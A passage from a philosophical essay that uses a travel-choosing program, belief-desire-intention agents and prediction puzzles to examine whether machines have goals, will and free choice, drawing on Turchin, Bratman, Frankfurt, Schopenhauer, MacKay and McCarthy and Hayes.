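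Boorse also disputes that functions require selection. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and although it is implausible that flippers evolved for digging, digging now seems to be one of their functions. His alternative derives functions from a system's goals and takes an organism's ultimate goals, survival and reproduction, as given. This does not settle the dispute with Jonas, because an account of what a thermostat's parts contribute to its goals does not show that the thermostat has goals.

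If we judge purposes by a history of selection, the line between organisms and machines falls in a different place from where Jonas draws it. Manufacturers keep making thermostats because thermostats keep rooms warm, so the thermostat's behaviour also has a history that explains it by its results. Even if buyers select thermostats for their own purposes, it does not follow that the thermostat only serves those purposes, because a purpose that began as someone else's can evidently become an animal's own. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, and a sheepdog that strains to get at a flock seems to want to herd on its own account. The dog differs from the thermostat in what it is like and in what it can suffer, and neither its stored goals nor its history of selection quite captures this.

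### Goals given and goals adopted

Gordon Pask, an English cybernetician who built teaching machines, thought the arguments about purpose had used too narrow an idea of a goal. In a 1969 paper on extending the meaning of "goal", he distinguished what he called taciturn systems from language-oriented systems. An observer states or discovers the goal of a taciturn system, such as a thermostat, torpedo or flush toilet, and from then on treats it as the purpose for the system. Anyone who knows the language of a language-oriented system can ask it to adopt a goal, and the system can state and explain its own goals in that language.

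If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the householder finds that too warm, the householder turns the dial. A person who has agreed to keep the house at 20 may question the goal, by pointing out that it would be cheaper to wear a jumper or by asking whether the aim was comfort or protecting the piano. Pask's extension therefore includes goals that two parties work out between them and that neither had at the start. An observer who wants to know the goal of such a system can ask instead of assigning one.

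Shakey falls between these types. People could give it a goal in a formal language, but it could not refuse or ask what the goal was for. It set some goals for itself, such as getting next to a box before pushing it, but these lasted only as long as they served the task. STRIPS had no procedure for deciding that the task was not worth doing.

Powers's reorganising system goes further, because it can change goals at the top of the hierarchy. But it changes them at random, and inherited values determine which changes last. A machine built this way could end up with goals its designer never thought of but still be unable to question the values that selected them. People cannot revise all their values at once either, but a person can adopt an ambition, notice that it is making them miserable, and wonder whether misery is a good enough reason to give it up. To do the same, a machine would have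 to be able to evaluate the standard it uses to judge its goals.

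## Choosing and whether it amounts to will

A machine that keeps a goal still has to choose an action that serves it. Turchin thought that when people speak of their own will, they mean this choosing more than keeping the goal. The simplest way to examine his claim is to follow one choice from start to finish.

### One choice with three options

A woman has an appointment at ten o'clock in another town, and a program on her phone chooses how she will travel. First it lists the options: an express train, a slow train and a bus. Then it predicts what each would lead to. Past records suggest that the express gets in after ten on 5 per cent of mornings, the slow train on 20 per cent and the bus on 50 per cent. It scores each option by adding the fare to the expected cost of being late, and takes the option with the lowest total:

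total = fare + L × (chance of being late).

Here L is the harm that lateness would do her, in pounds. The table gives the totals for three values of L.

| Option | Fare | Chance of being late | Total if L = 10 | Total if L = 100 | Total if L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express train | £40 | 5% | 40.50 | 45 | 55 |
| Slow train | £15 | 20% | 17 | 35 | 75 |
| Bus | £8 | 50% | 13 | 58 | 158 |

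If L is 100, the program picks the slow train. If she is meeting a friend who doesn't mind waiting, L might be 10, and the bus is best. For a job interview, L might be 300, and she should take the express. The bus is best when L is below about 23, the slow train when L is between about 23 and 167, and the express when L is higher.

The choice also depends on the information. If repairs on the line make the slow train late on 60 per cent of mornings, its total at L = 100 rises from 35 to 75, and the express becomes the best option. Joslyn and Turchin gave knowledge the role of limiting the options, but here it also changes which option is best, since all three are still available after the repairs begin.

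The method has limits. The program cannot choose a lift from a neighbour, because that isn't on its list. Scoring each option with a single number also rules out circular preferences like those of the animal in McCulloch's circuit, because if A scores lower than B and B lower than C, C cannot score lower than A. In chess, and in most of life, there are too many options to score. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real agents usually stop at the first option they find that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Ashby's homeostat did something like this when it stopped at the first setting that kept its magnets within their limits.

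The information device supplies the timetable, fares and delay records, while the decision maker contributes the value of L and the rule "take the smallest total".

### What the timetable leaves out

Joslyn and Turchin's main reason for distinguishing will from knowledge is that a railway timetable will never tell you where you want to go. In the travel program, three travellers can have identical timetables, fares and records and still take three different vehicles, because nothing in the shared information determines L. David Hume had argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) for the general principle that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

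But a timetable is a convenient example, because it contains nothing that anyone is likely to care about for its own sake. Suppose the woman learns from a letter that her sister is in hospital in Leeds. The letter gives her only information, yet it seems to determine where she wants to go. A follower of Hume will answer that it does so only because she already cares about her sister, since a stranger who opened the letter by mistake would learn the same facts and stay at home.

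Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that anyone who acts on purpose has a desire to do so, but he denied that the desire is always separate from the reason for acting. Someone who learns that she will have toothache next week unless she sees a dentist has a reason to book an appointment. Nagel held that recognising this reason can produce her desire to go. Hume's account clearly fits the travel program, which cannot rank the options until somebody supplies L. Philosophers still dispute whether it fits people, and the timetable example doesn't resolve that dispute.

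Adding the missing preference to the timetable would not make anyone act on it. The woman's neighbour could read "she wants to go to Leeds", believe it and stay where he is. McCarthy's airport program stored a similar sentence, which stated that the person wanted to be at the airport, so McCarthy also gave the program a rule that it should carry out any command it deduced. Another sentence could not have replaced this rule. Lewis Carroll made the same point about logic in 1895. His tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but insists that Achilles write down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. When Achilles does so, the tortoise asks for another premise linking the new list to the conclusion, and no number of added premises will draw the conclusion for him.

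So information alone doesn't determine a preference, and a store of statements doesn't act by itself. This doesn't imply that people have a separate faculty of will, and the philosopher Gotthard Günther argued in *Cognition and Volition* that they don't. He traced a long quarrel over whether reason or will comes first. Thomas Aquinas held that knowledge of the good determines the will, and Duns Scotus and others replied that a will determined this way would lose its power to do the opposite. Günther thought the quarrel had lasted two thousand years because both sides treated reason and will as distinct faculties. He argued that they are the same activity of the mind seen from two viewpoints, since thinking requires a will to think and willing requires perceiving something that serves as a motive.

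This argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because two things can need each other without being the same thing, as fuel and oxygen do in a fire. But the timetable argument doesn't refute Günther either. A commuter's habit of walking to platform 2 at eight o'clock is a single habit that can contain both a fact about the trains and an aim.

Günther also claimed that there was as yet no scientific theory of decision making. He compared treating logic as a theory of thinking to confusing furniture with the movers who brought it, because logic describes the contents and results of thought but not the process. The formula for choosing a train arguably isn't a theory of decision making either, since it identifies the best option but not how a person comes to decide.

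### Turchin's definitions of will

In his 1993 paper, Turchin identified our will with a decision maker that keeps goals, but he denied that will is a list of preferences. He argued that preferences are representations, while will is the quality that chooses and acts. In the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Action*, he again describes will as the quality that makes it possible to choose and act, and adds that will and action are inseparable. Joslyn and Turchin call will the agency that "selects, or resolves uncertainty", and a few lines later use the word for our desires and intentions taken together.

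The travel program shows that these descriptions conflict. By Turchin's reasoning, L is a representation, since it is a number that stands for how much lateness matters. Without L, all that remains of the decision maker is the rule "take the smallest total", which is the same for the woman meeting a friend and the woman going to an interview. If will is what chooses, as distinct from what is preferred, the two women have the same will although they want different things. In that case will is not what the timetable left out, because that was where someone wants to go, which is a preference.

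It is also unclear what uncertainty the program resolves, because the uncertainty is the observer's and depends on what they know. Someone who knows only that there are three equally likely options lacks log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about what the program will do, and the choice supplies it. But someone who knows the figures, L and the rule can work out the choice in advance, so the program resolves no uncertainty for them.

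Now suppose that the woman rolls a die instead, taking the express on a 1 or 2, the slow train on a 3 or 4 and the bus on a 5 or 6. The roll resolves 1.58 bits of uncertainty for everybody, since even the die's manufacturer can't predict it in practice. The die selects as definitely as the program does, but it keeps no goal and would pick the bus just as often on the morning of an interview. It qualifies as will at least as well as the program if will is whatever resolves uncertainty, but it doesn't qualify if will is a decision maker that keeps goals. Ordinary speech supports the goal-keeping definition, because people roll dice when they have no preference or don't want to be the one who decides.

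In *Action*, Turchin finds it reasonable to speak of an agent that exists only to cause an act of radioactive decay, and that chooses at each moment between decay and no decay. *Agent* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1992) postulates an agent for every action, and calls it the "chance" agent when nothing more specific is known. Turchin thought that the choosing agent immediately explains why radioactivity follows an exponential law. If each of 1,000 atoms has a 10 per cent chance of decaying in any hour, about 900 will be left after one hour, 810 after two and 729 after three, which is an exponential decline. But the constant chance gives this result without an agent. An agent that became more likely to choose decay the longer it waited, or that took account of its neighbours, would produce a different curve. To get the exponential one, Turchin has to suppose an agent whose choices depend on nothing,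 and it is hard to see what calling these events choices adds.

Treating will as a quality that produces choices raises an older difficulty. In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) asks what distinguishes the things a person does from the things that merely happen to them, and notes that answering "volition" "just pushes the question back a step". Gilbert Ryle had already described the threatened regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If an act is voluntary because an act of will caused it, we can ask whether that act of will was itself voluntary. If it was, it needs another act of will to cause it, and if it was not, it is unclear how it could make anything else voluntary.

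The travel program avoids the regress because it compares the three totals without first choosing to. This suggests a way to reconcile most of what Turchin wrote. Will could be the goal and the comparison working together, so that L belongs to the will because the program uses it to rank actions, whatever else it stands for. This definition fits the timetable argument and the description of a decision maker that keeps goals, and it excludes dice and atoms. But Turchin would have to give up the claim that preferences fall outside the will because they are representations. Part of the will would then be a representation, making the line between the two halves of his formula less clear.

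### Deutsch on commitment

People also use the word "will" to mean keeping to a decision, as when they call someone strong-willed. Neither the program nor the die has will in this sense. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who applied cybernetics to governments in *The Nerves of Government* (1963), gave a similar definition, on which a system has a will when it treats a decision as settled and blocks later messages incompatible with it.

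A system that never settled on a choice could have trouble finishing anything. Suppose a program advises a woman whether to take the express or the slow train, which leave from stations in opposite directions, each ten minutes' walk from her house. The program recalculates every minute using live reports of delays. After she has walked four minutes towards one station, a report changes the recommendation and she turns round. Three minutes later, another report changes it back. She misses both trains, even though each recommendation was the best available at the time.

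Deutsch's general theory of messages suggests how a machine could avoid this. In *Political Self-awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, another chapter of the book, Deutsch (1966) distinguishes primary messages, which refer to events outside the system, from secondary messages, which refer to other messages. "The express is five minutes late" is a primary message. An instruction to disregard further reports about the express would be secondary. A program with such an instruction could commit to the slow train and ignore the reports.

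Blocking messages isn't sufficient for will, since a wound-up toy car blocks every message and has no will. The blocking has to be selective. A woman determined to catch the slow train ignores news about the express but still notices that the pavement ahead is closed. Selective blocking can also go wrong, as when she ignores a report that the slow train is not running. Deutsch saw this danger in governments. He described power as, in a sense, the ability to afford not to learn, and a government that shuts out bad news can continue only while it is strong enough to bear the consequences.

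His definition also challenges Joslyn and Turchin's claim that the content of our knowledge is independent of our will, since we can't change it by changing our preferences. The claim is true of the woman's belief that the slow train leaves at eight, which won't change just because she would like the train to leave later. But if her commitment keeps her from reading the report of a cancellation, her will has affected what she knows.

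### Intentions as a third store

Joslyn and Turchin contrast beliefs with "desires or intentions", apparently treating the last two as interchangeable. In the same passage they observe that we can change our intentions without doing anything that others can see. This is more plausible for intentions than for desires. A person can silently decide to stay at home after all, but a thirsty person who decides not to drink is still thirsty. In this respect thirst is more like a belief, since we can't change it by deciding to. Their observation also fits badly with Turchin's statement that will and action are inseparable.

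The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is not a belief, a desire, or a combination of the two. Part of his argument concerns consistency. Suppose a man wants to go to a concert on Friday evening and also wants to visit his mother then, but she lives too far away for him to do both. He can rationally want both, but he makes a mistake if he intends to do both while knowing that he can't.

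Bratman had illustrated the difference in 1984 with an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to guide a missile into a target. The player knows that the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets, but hitting either one wins a prize, so playing both is the best strategy. The player aims at each target and corrects each missile as it drifts. If aiming at a target meant intending to hit it, the player would have two intentions that they know to be incompatible, and would be irrational. Since the strategy is sensible, Bratman concluded that a goal can guide someone's behaviour without being something they intend to achieve. By the standards of cybernetics, each hand is running a feedback loop with its own goal, but nothing in the loops shows which goals the player has settled on.

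He also pointed out that intentions tend to last, because a person who has decided doesn't normally reopen the question without a reason. Intentions also create further problems to solve. Once the woman intends to take the slow train, she has to work out how to get from the station to her appointment. And they rule out options, so she stops considering breakfasts that would make her miss the train. A desire to take the slow train would not have these effects by itself. If two trains were equally good, her desires would remain balanced even after she had picked one, but she would still have to book a taxi that suited her choice.

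Bratman thought that agents need intentions because their time and computing power are limited. With David Israel and Martha Pollack, he turned this idea into a design for a machine in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). The machine keeps its adopted plans separate from its beliefs and desires. When a new option comes up, a filter checks whether it is compatible with those plans. The filter rejects most incompatible options, but an override lets the machine reconsider if an option looks important enough. This resembles Deutsch's blocking, with a safeguard against blocking too much.

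Designs of this kind became known as belief-desire-intention systems. A typical one repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, generates options from its beliefs and desires, selects some of these as intentions, and carries out a step of the plan for one intention. It drops an intention when it has achieved it or believes that it can't. At SRI International, where researchers had earlier built Shakey, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built an early example, the Procedural Reasoning System, and tried it on diagnosing faults in a space shuttle's thrusters. In 1991 Anand Rao and Georgeff published a formal logic in which intentions have the same standing as beliefs and goals and do not reduce to them.

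How firmly an agent commits to its plans measurably affects its performance. David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. "Bold" agents finished a plan before they reconsidered it, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted less time on planning. The cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because the bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

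These systems look like counterexamples to Turchin's claim that there is nothing beyond knowledge and will, and they were running before he published it. He could reply that an intention is a goal the agent has adopted, so the third store, which holds intentions, is part of the decision maker. That grouping is natural but not required. A designer can make an agent bolder without changing its beliefs or desires, so the third store is separate by the same test that separated Shakey's information store from its goal. If "decision maker" covers everything that isn't information, Turchin's claim is true by definition, whatever engineers build.

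It is also not obvious that intentions belong on the decision maker's side. When the woman books a taxi for 9.40, she relies on being at the station by then, much as she relies on the timetable. J. David Velleman has argued that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do, which the agent makes true by acting on it. On his view, Turchin would have to put intentions at least partly in the information device.

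Another defence of the two-part model is that intentions are only a shortcut. Adding a £5 charge for every change of plan would make the travel program steadier without a third store. The program would then stay with a slow train at 35 when another option fell to 33, but switch if that option fell to 25. A program with unlimited computing power could also score whole journeys, including taxis, without choosing the train first. Both points are right, and they fit Bratman's own explanation of what intentions are for. But all known agents have limited computing power, so an account of them can't leave out the shortcut just because an ideal agent wouldn't need it.

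### Weakness of will

A man decides that he ought to stop after one drink, then orders a second. The travel program cannot do anything like this, because it always takes the option with the lowest total unless it malfunctions. Plato's Socrates held that people are much the same and that whoever does wrong is mistaken about what is good, so on his view the man's fault lies in his information device.

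Some lapses are changes of mind, which a single decision maker can produce. The psychiatrist George Ainslie collected evidence that people and pigeons discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose a person values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and can have either a reward of 50 on some future day or a reward of 100 three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward, its value is 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one's is 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person plans to wait. On the day itself, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger only 25, so the person takes the 50, even though neither the formula nor the facts about the rewards have changed.

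But the man with the drink may not have changed his mind. Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) is about people who intentionally do one thing while still judging that another would be better. This requires that the ranking someone accepts can differ from the ranking that moves them. A machine could have this structure. If an engineer put a planner like Shakey's on top of a circuit like the tortoise's, and gave the circuit control of the wheels, the robot could work out that it should stay away from a lamp and drive towards it anyway. It would need no new kind of part, but it would have two decision makers, so "the decision maker" would no longer refer to one thing that could be its will.

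### Wants about wants

Harry Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures in their capacity to care about which of their desires moves them. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described two drug addicts who crave the drug but also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win, and feels defeated when the craving moves him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire wins. He may be just as torn, but when he takes the drug, he frustrates only his desire not to take it.

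Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for some desire to be one's will. He illustrated the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor has no wish to take the drug and doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. By this standard the travel program is a wanton, an agent without second-order volitions, since it acts on whatever L it holds and has no preference about what L should be.

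Defenders of the two-part model can answer that wants about wants are further goals inside the same decision maker. An engineer could add a second score that rates the weights instead of the journeys. Suppose the woman's L rises to 300 whenever she is anxious, and she would rather not be ruled by anxiety. The program could record her L each morning and reset any value above 100 to 100. The information device would then have to monitor the decision maker as well as the trains. Deutsch's secondary messages are similarly reflexive, because they are messages about the system's own messages. He suggested that a system with such messages could be said to know that it knows, and that this is perhaps the simplest pattern of what people call consciousness.

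The extra layer doesn't by itself reproduce Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The cruise control that adjusts its own set speed also has one goal governing another, but it would be strange to say it sides with one motive against another. Frankfurt's account requires the higher want to represent the person's own view in the conflict. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that being higher is not enough for this, because a want about a want is still only a want, and the addict might have a further want that opposes it.

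If Watson's objection is right, it helps defenders of the two-part model, because wants about wants are just more of what the decision maker already contained. Watson's own solution helps them less. He distinguished what people want from what they value, or judge to be good, and held that the unwilling addict is defeated because he acts against his values. But a judgement that something is good seems at least as much a belief as a desire, and Miller, Galanter and Pribram had put values in the Image, with everything else a person has learned. The addict's craving would then be in his decision maker, and the judgement he regards as his own would be in the part that Turchin called knowledge.

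## Whether a mechanism's choice can be free

Most people would hesitate to call the travel program's choice free, since anyone with its figures can predict it. If the brain is also a mechanism, someone with enough information could in principle predict the woman's choices too. Turchin answered that the world is not deterministic, meaning that its state at one time does not fix every later state. Other writers accepted that the world might be deterministic and looked for a kind of freedom that a deterministic mechanism could have.

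### Quantum chance and free will

Turchin's *Determinism vs. Freedom* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1991) describes how nineteenth-century physicists pictured the world. The positions and velocities of particles determined the forces between them, and the forces determined how the particles would move next. People are made of particles, so in this picture they had as much freedom as a wound-up watch. Turchin argues that quantum mechanics replaced this picture with one in which the laws of nature only restrict what can happen. He points out that the most general laws are conservation laws. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out any event that would change the total energy, but it does not determine which of the other events will occur.

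Some physicists dispute this claim, because quantum mechanics also has deterministic interpretations. Turchin adds that what an outside observer sees as quantum unpredictability is the same openness of the future that we know from within as free will. He considers free will a primary concept that nothing else can explain. He derives necessity from it, since we call something necessary when we cannot change it at will.

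But an unpredictable event need not be under anyone's control. A book review in Inference accepts that freedom requires indeterminism but denies that a particle moving indeterministically is making free decisions. *More mishigas about free will, this time in the TLS* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) quotes Ismael, who says that we don't want random events in the brain to control our actions any more than we want the initial conditions of the universe to.

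Suppose an engineer connects the travel program to a detector of radioactive decay. On one morning in ten, the detector makes the program ignore the totals and pick one of the three options at random. On the day of the job interview, the express scores 55, the slow train 75 and the bus 158, so a random pick scores 96 on average. The program's average score rises from 55 to 59.1 (0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 96), and higher scores are worse. The philosopher Michael Garnett calls this sort of difficulty the rational cost problem. According to *Reply to Michael Garnett*, he separates it from the agency problem, which is roughly whether a chance event can be the agent's own doing.

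Peter van Inwagen sharpened the agency problem by imagining replays. If the world went back a thousand times to the moment before a woman's decision, she might take the express in about half the replays and the slow train in the rest. Her reasons would be the same every time, so which train she took would seem a matter of luck. McCall and Lowe, in *Indeterminist Free Will*, reply that one has to locate the indeterminism more precisely within the process of deciding. Daniel Dennett had suggested one such location in 1978, when he proposed that chance might affect which considerations come to mind. A random search could sometimes add the neighbour's lift to the program's list, and the program would then choose the lift because it had the lowest total. Chance does no harm here, since the program still has a reason for its choice. But an ordinary random-number routine, which is a deterministic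 calculation with irregular results, would work just as well.

Turchin could answer that "chance" describes only how a choice looks from outside. But quantum mechanics gives definite probabilities for outcomes, so calling the woman's choices free would add no more than calling atomic decay a choice. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson looks for room for freedom in a different kind of unpredictability, where nobody can assign probabilities even in principle. The quantum unpredictability that Turchin identifies with free will is not of this kind.

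Turchin's example machines (the travel program, Shakey and the homeostat) would all work in a deterministic world, and engineers design digital computers so that random fluctuations in their circuits don't change the results. If our will is a decision maker like the ones in these machines, then it doesn't require quantum chance. If our will does require quantum chance, then we have something the machines lack, and Turchin can't use them to show that there is nothing beyond the kind of knowledge and will they have.

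### Schopenhauer on the necessity of actions

Schopenhauer, whose formula Turchin wanted to support, held that every human action happens necessarily. He defended this view in an essay published in 1841, which won a prize from the Royal Society of Sciences in Norway. The society had asked whether self-consciousness can prove the freedom of the will, and Janaway (2012), in *Necessity, responsibility and character*, explains why Schopenhauer answered no. A person can know from within that "I can do what I will", meaning that if they decided to turn left, they would. But this leaves open whether they could have decided differently, and they can't learn what caused the decision by looking inward.

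Schopenhauer imagines a man who finishes work at six and tells himself that he could go to the theatre, visit a friend or leave town for ever, but is freely going home to his wife. He compares the man to pond water that says it could form waves or shoot up in a fountain, but is freely lying still. Water does those things only when the right causes are present, and Schopenhauer thinks the same is true of the man.

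He gave two arguments for this. The first, from Kant, is that we know independently of experience that every event in the world we perceive has a cause that necessitates it. The second is that causes work throughout nature without a break. Physical forces move stones, stimuli such as sunlight make plants grow, and motives move animals and people. A motive is a perception or thought that causes an action, even if the thought is reasoning done a week earlier.

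Quantum mechanics gives Turchin a reason to reject the first argument, but it does not help him with Schopenhauer's point about self-consciousness. If looking inward can't reveal whether a decision was caused, then feeling free is not evidence that the decision was undetermined. The two-part machines also fit Schopenhauer's view of action better than Turchin's. In the travel program, the fares and delay records act as motives, the value of L and the rule for comparing totals act as the character, and together they allow only one result.

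Schopenhauer still thought that people are responsible, though more for what they are than for what they do, because their actions reveal a character that lies outside time and causation. But Janaway argues that this character can't coherently belong to an individual person, which would leave the individual without freedom of will. Even if Schopenhauer could answer this objection, unlike Turchin, he does not locate freedom in particular events.

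### MacKay's argument from predictions

Donald MacKay, who had designed artificial agents with goals and representations, did not rely on chance and granted, for the sake of argument, that the brain is completely deterministic. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) traces MacKay's argument to a puzzle he presented to the Ratio Club in about 1952. He had imagined people inspecting their own brains, and noticed that looking at certain parts of the visual system would change what they were looking at. The same difficulty arises for the part of the brain that stores a person's beliefs.

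1. What a person believes depends on the physical state of part of the brain, so the person can't acquire a new belief without a change in that state.
2. An observer with a complete description of the brain just before a choice could, if the brain is deterministic, work out what the person will do.
3. If the person came to believe this description before choosing, the brain would no longer be in the state described.
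4. There is therefore no complete description of the brain that the person would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.
5. The outcome is not inevitable for the person, even though an observer who keeps quiet can be certain of it.

MacKay's version of the fourth step is that no such description has an unconditional claim to the person's assent. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) defines an unconditional claim as one that obliges people to assent, like it or not, once they accept the theory and the data. An astronomer's predicted date for an eclipse has such a claim, because the eclipse will happen whether or not anyone believes the prediction.

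Suppose an observer has scanned the brains of three women who are choosing between a slow train and an express. The table lists what each will do, depending on what she comes to believe about her choice.

| Chooser | If she believes no prediction | If she believes "you will take the slow train" | If she believes "you will take the express" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Slow train | Express | Slow train |
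| Suggestible | Slow train | Slow train | Express |
| Settled | Slow train | Slow train | Slow train |

If the observer keeps quiet, he can correctly predict that all three will take the slow train. But he can't give the contrary woman a prediction of her choice that she will believe and that will come true. If he expects her to defy a prediction of the slow train and announces the express instead, she takes the slow train. *Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven, describes people like her, who care more about proving a predictor wrong than about the merits of the options. Scriven thought such cases were common in cards, business, love and war.

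The observer can adjust his prediction to allow for the suggestible woman's belief in it. If he predicts that she will take the express and she believes him, she takes it, and MacKay accepted that she would then be right to believe the prediction. But he denied that she would be wrong to disbelieve it, because she would then ignore it and take the slow train. By contrast, anyone who disbelieves the date of an eclipse is mistaken.

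William Hasker objected in 1978 that the observer might also know that she will believe him. Her brain would then guarantee both the belief and the choice, so she could not in fact prove him wrong. MacKay replied that, as a matter of logic, disbelief would still have made the prediction false. But someone may be unable to disbelieve a prediction even if they would be right to. Hasker answered that no prediction could meet MacKay's standard, so MacKay's conclusion was an uninformative tautology. Coghill also considers adjusted predictions a strong counterexample, because MacKay had defined a free agent as one who could falsify any prediction they knew about.

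The settled woman raises another difficulty. If the observer tells her that she will take the slow train whatever she believes, she is right to believe him and would be wrong not to. MacKay could correctly reply that a complete description of her brain would still become false once she believed it, but she only wants to know which train she will take, and the shorter prediction tells her that. By MacKay's standard, her action is therefore inevitable for her. Yet people often regard their most settled choices, such as refusing to betray a friend, as especially their own.

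Other critics objected to the idea that a prediction could hold for the observer but not for the chooser. C. J. F. Williams compared such a prediction with the statement "you are wrong to think that today is Tuesday", which can be true even though the person addressed can't believe it without giving up the mistake it describes. MacKay answered in *Logical Indeterminacy and Freewill* (1960) that this person can change their mind and then accept that they were mistaken, whereas informing the chooser can't make the description of her present brain correct for her. The difference is smaller than he suggested, since he also thought that she could accept the description afterwards.

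J. W. N. Watkins liked MacKay's conclusion but wanted to state it in terms that were true for everybody. MacKay (1971) replied in *Choice in a Mechanistic Universe*, where he conceded that the chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers hold a correct prediction of her choice. She would be deluding herself if she thought she could falsify their secret prediction. This is a large concession, because people who worry about determinism usually worry about what will happen, not only about what someone could tell them beforehand.

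In *Free Will in a Mechanistic Universe?* (1970), the physicist Peter Landsberg and his colleague D. A. Evans, like Scriven, used a self-defeating prediction to argue that, given some minimal assumptions, there are limits to what any part of a universe can predict, even if that universe is deterministic. This supports MacKay's claim about predictions, but being unpredictable in this way may involve very little freedom. An electrician could build a box with a switch marked "the lamp will be on" and "the lamp will be off", and wire the lamp to do the opposite. No prediction entered on the switch would come true, but nobody would call the box free. MacKay could reply that the box has no beliefs, so it makes no sense to ask what it would be right to believe. His argument would then apply only to agents that can believe things about themselves, and he would need a further reason to call their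 choices free.

Coghill finds a different fault in the word "inevitable". In a deterministic world, it is necessary that if the woman's brain is in a certain state, she will take the slow train. Everyone, including her, can accept this. It doesn't follow that if her brain is in that state, taking the slow train is itself necessary. The outcome therefore isn't inevitable for the observer either, and MacKay's contrast between them disappears. Coghill tries to repair the argument by comparing a world in which the observer keeps quiet with one in which he informs her. In the second world her brain isn't in the state he described, so his description doesn't imply which train she will take, and Coghill concludes that either choice is possible. But in that world her brain is in some other state, which also leads to only one train, and the choice looks open only because the description omits that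 state.

MacKay's argument does explain why the woman can't use a complete account of her brain to avoid deciding. Until she decides, the account leaves out the effect that reading it would have on her. Ismael similarly argues that people can't take a passive attitude towards the judgements they reach by deliberating, as if those judgements already existed and only had to be represented. This gives a deterministic agent a reason to deliberate, but it does not show that the agent could do something else.

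### What an automaton can do

Deliberation seems to require alternatives. A person weighing three ways to travel assumes she can take any of them, and a program that reasons the same way has to make the same assumption. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program to be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". In a footnote, they call modern physics irrelevant to the problem of free will.

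One model treats the world as a set of automata, simple machines that send signals to one another and whose next states depend on their present states and the signals they receive. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and replace its signals with signals from outside the system. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would produce it, whether or not the automaton would actually send that sequence.

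In one of their examples, the second of three automata is a counter that starts at 0. At each step it adds the number it receives from the first automaton and twice the number it receives from the third. The first sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step. The third always sends 0, so the counter goes from 0 to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never reaches 1. But the first automaton *can* make it reach 1, because the counter would go to 1 if someone cut the line from the first automaton and sent a 1 along it at the first step. The third automaton can't, because whatever it sends, the counter still receives a 2 from the first automaton at the first step, and it never goes down.

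By this definition, the travel program can choose any of its three options, although its figures determine that it will choose the slow train. Until it compares the totals, it has not worked out what it will do, so McCarthy and Hayes think it appropriate for such a program to consider everything its outputs could achieve. This partly answers Schopenhauer's comparison with water. The pond could also become a fountain under other conditions, but nothing in the pond compares the alternatives, whereas the program's comparison is one of the causes of its choice.

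When outside signals also affect the result, "can" has two possible definitions. Under the first, a goalkeeper can stop a penalty only if a single sequence of movements would work regardless of the kick. The second allows the movements to depend on what the goalkeeper sees. No single dive would stop every possible penalty, but for each penalty there may be a dive that would stop it. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which definition was better.

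One obvious objection is that the definition makes agents too capable. By this definition, a thermostat can heat a house to 35 degrees because the signal "on" would do it, and a woman who is terrified of flying can board a plane because the right nerve signals would carry her up the steps. Philosophers raise the same objection to the view that a person could have acted otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. Fear may make them unable to choose.

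McCarthy and Hayes respond that one can make the cut in different places. If the cut is at the joints, a person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If the cut is at the nerves leading to the muscles, the muscles' limits count, so the person can't jump over the building but can still ride a unicycle, even without having learned. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, where the person's knowledge is stored. With the cut there, the person can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because they don't know it. Even this cut doesn't capture what someone means by "I can't leave without saying goodbye" when leaving that way would hurt a child's feelings. If the meaning of "can" kept getting narrower, it would eventually cover only what people actually do, and the word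 would have no use. McCarthy and Hayes therefore accept several meanings for different purposes.

This reply works for deliberation, which is what they needed. It doesn't settle whether the frightened woman is to blame for missing her flight, because that depends on where one makes the cut. McCarthy later argued that philosophers focus on what someone *could have* done because they are interested in praise and blame, and that one can explain "can" without settling those questions.

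### "I can" and the edge of the self

Joslyn and Turchin also use the phrase "I can" to define the border between knowledge and will, which they describe as the not-I and the I. Knowledge falls outside the border because we can't alter it at will. Our intentions, which we can alter, fall inside, and Joslyn and Turchin consider them the essence of the self.

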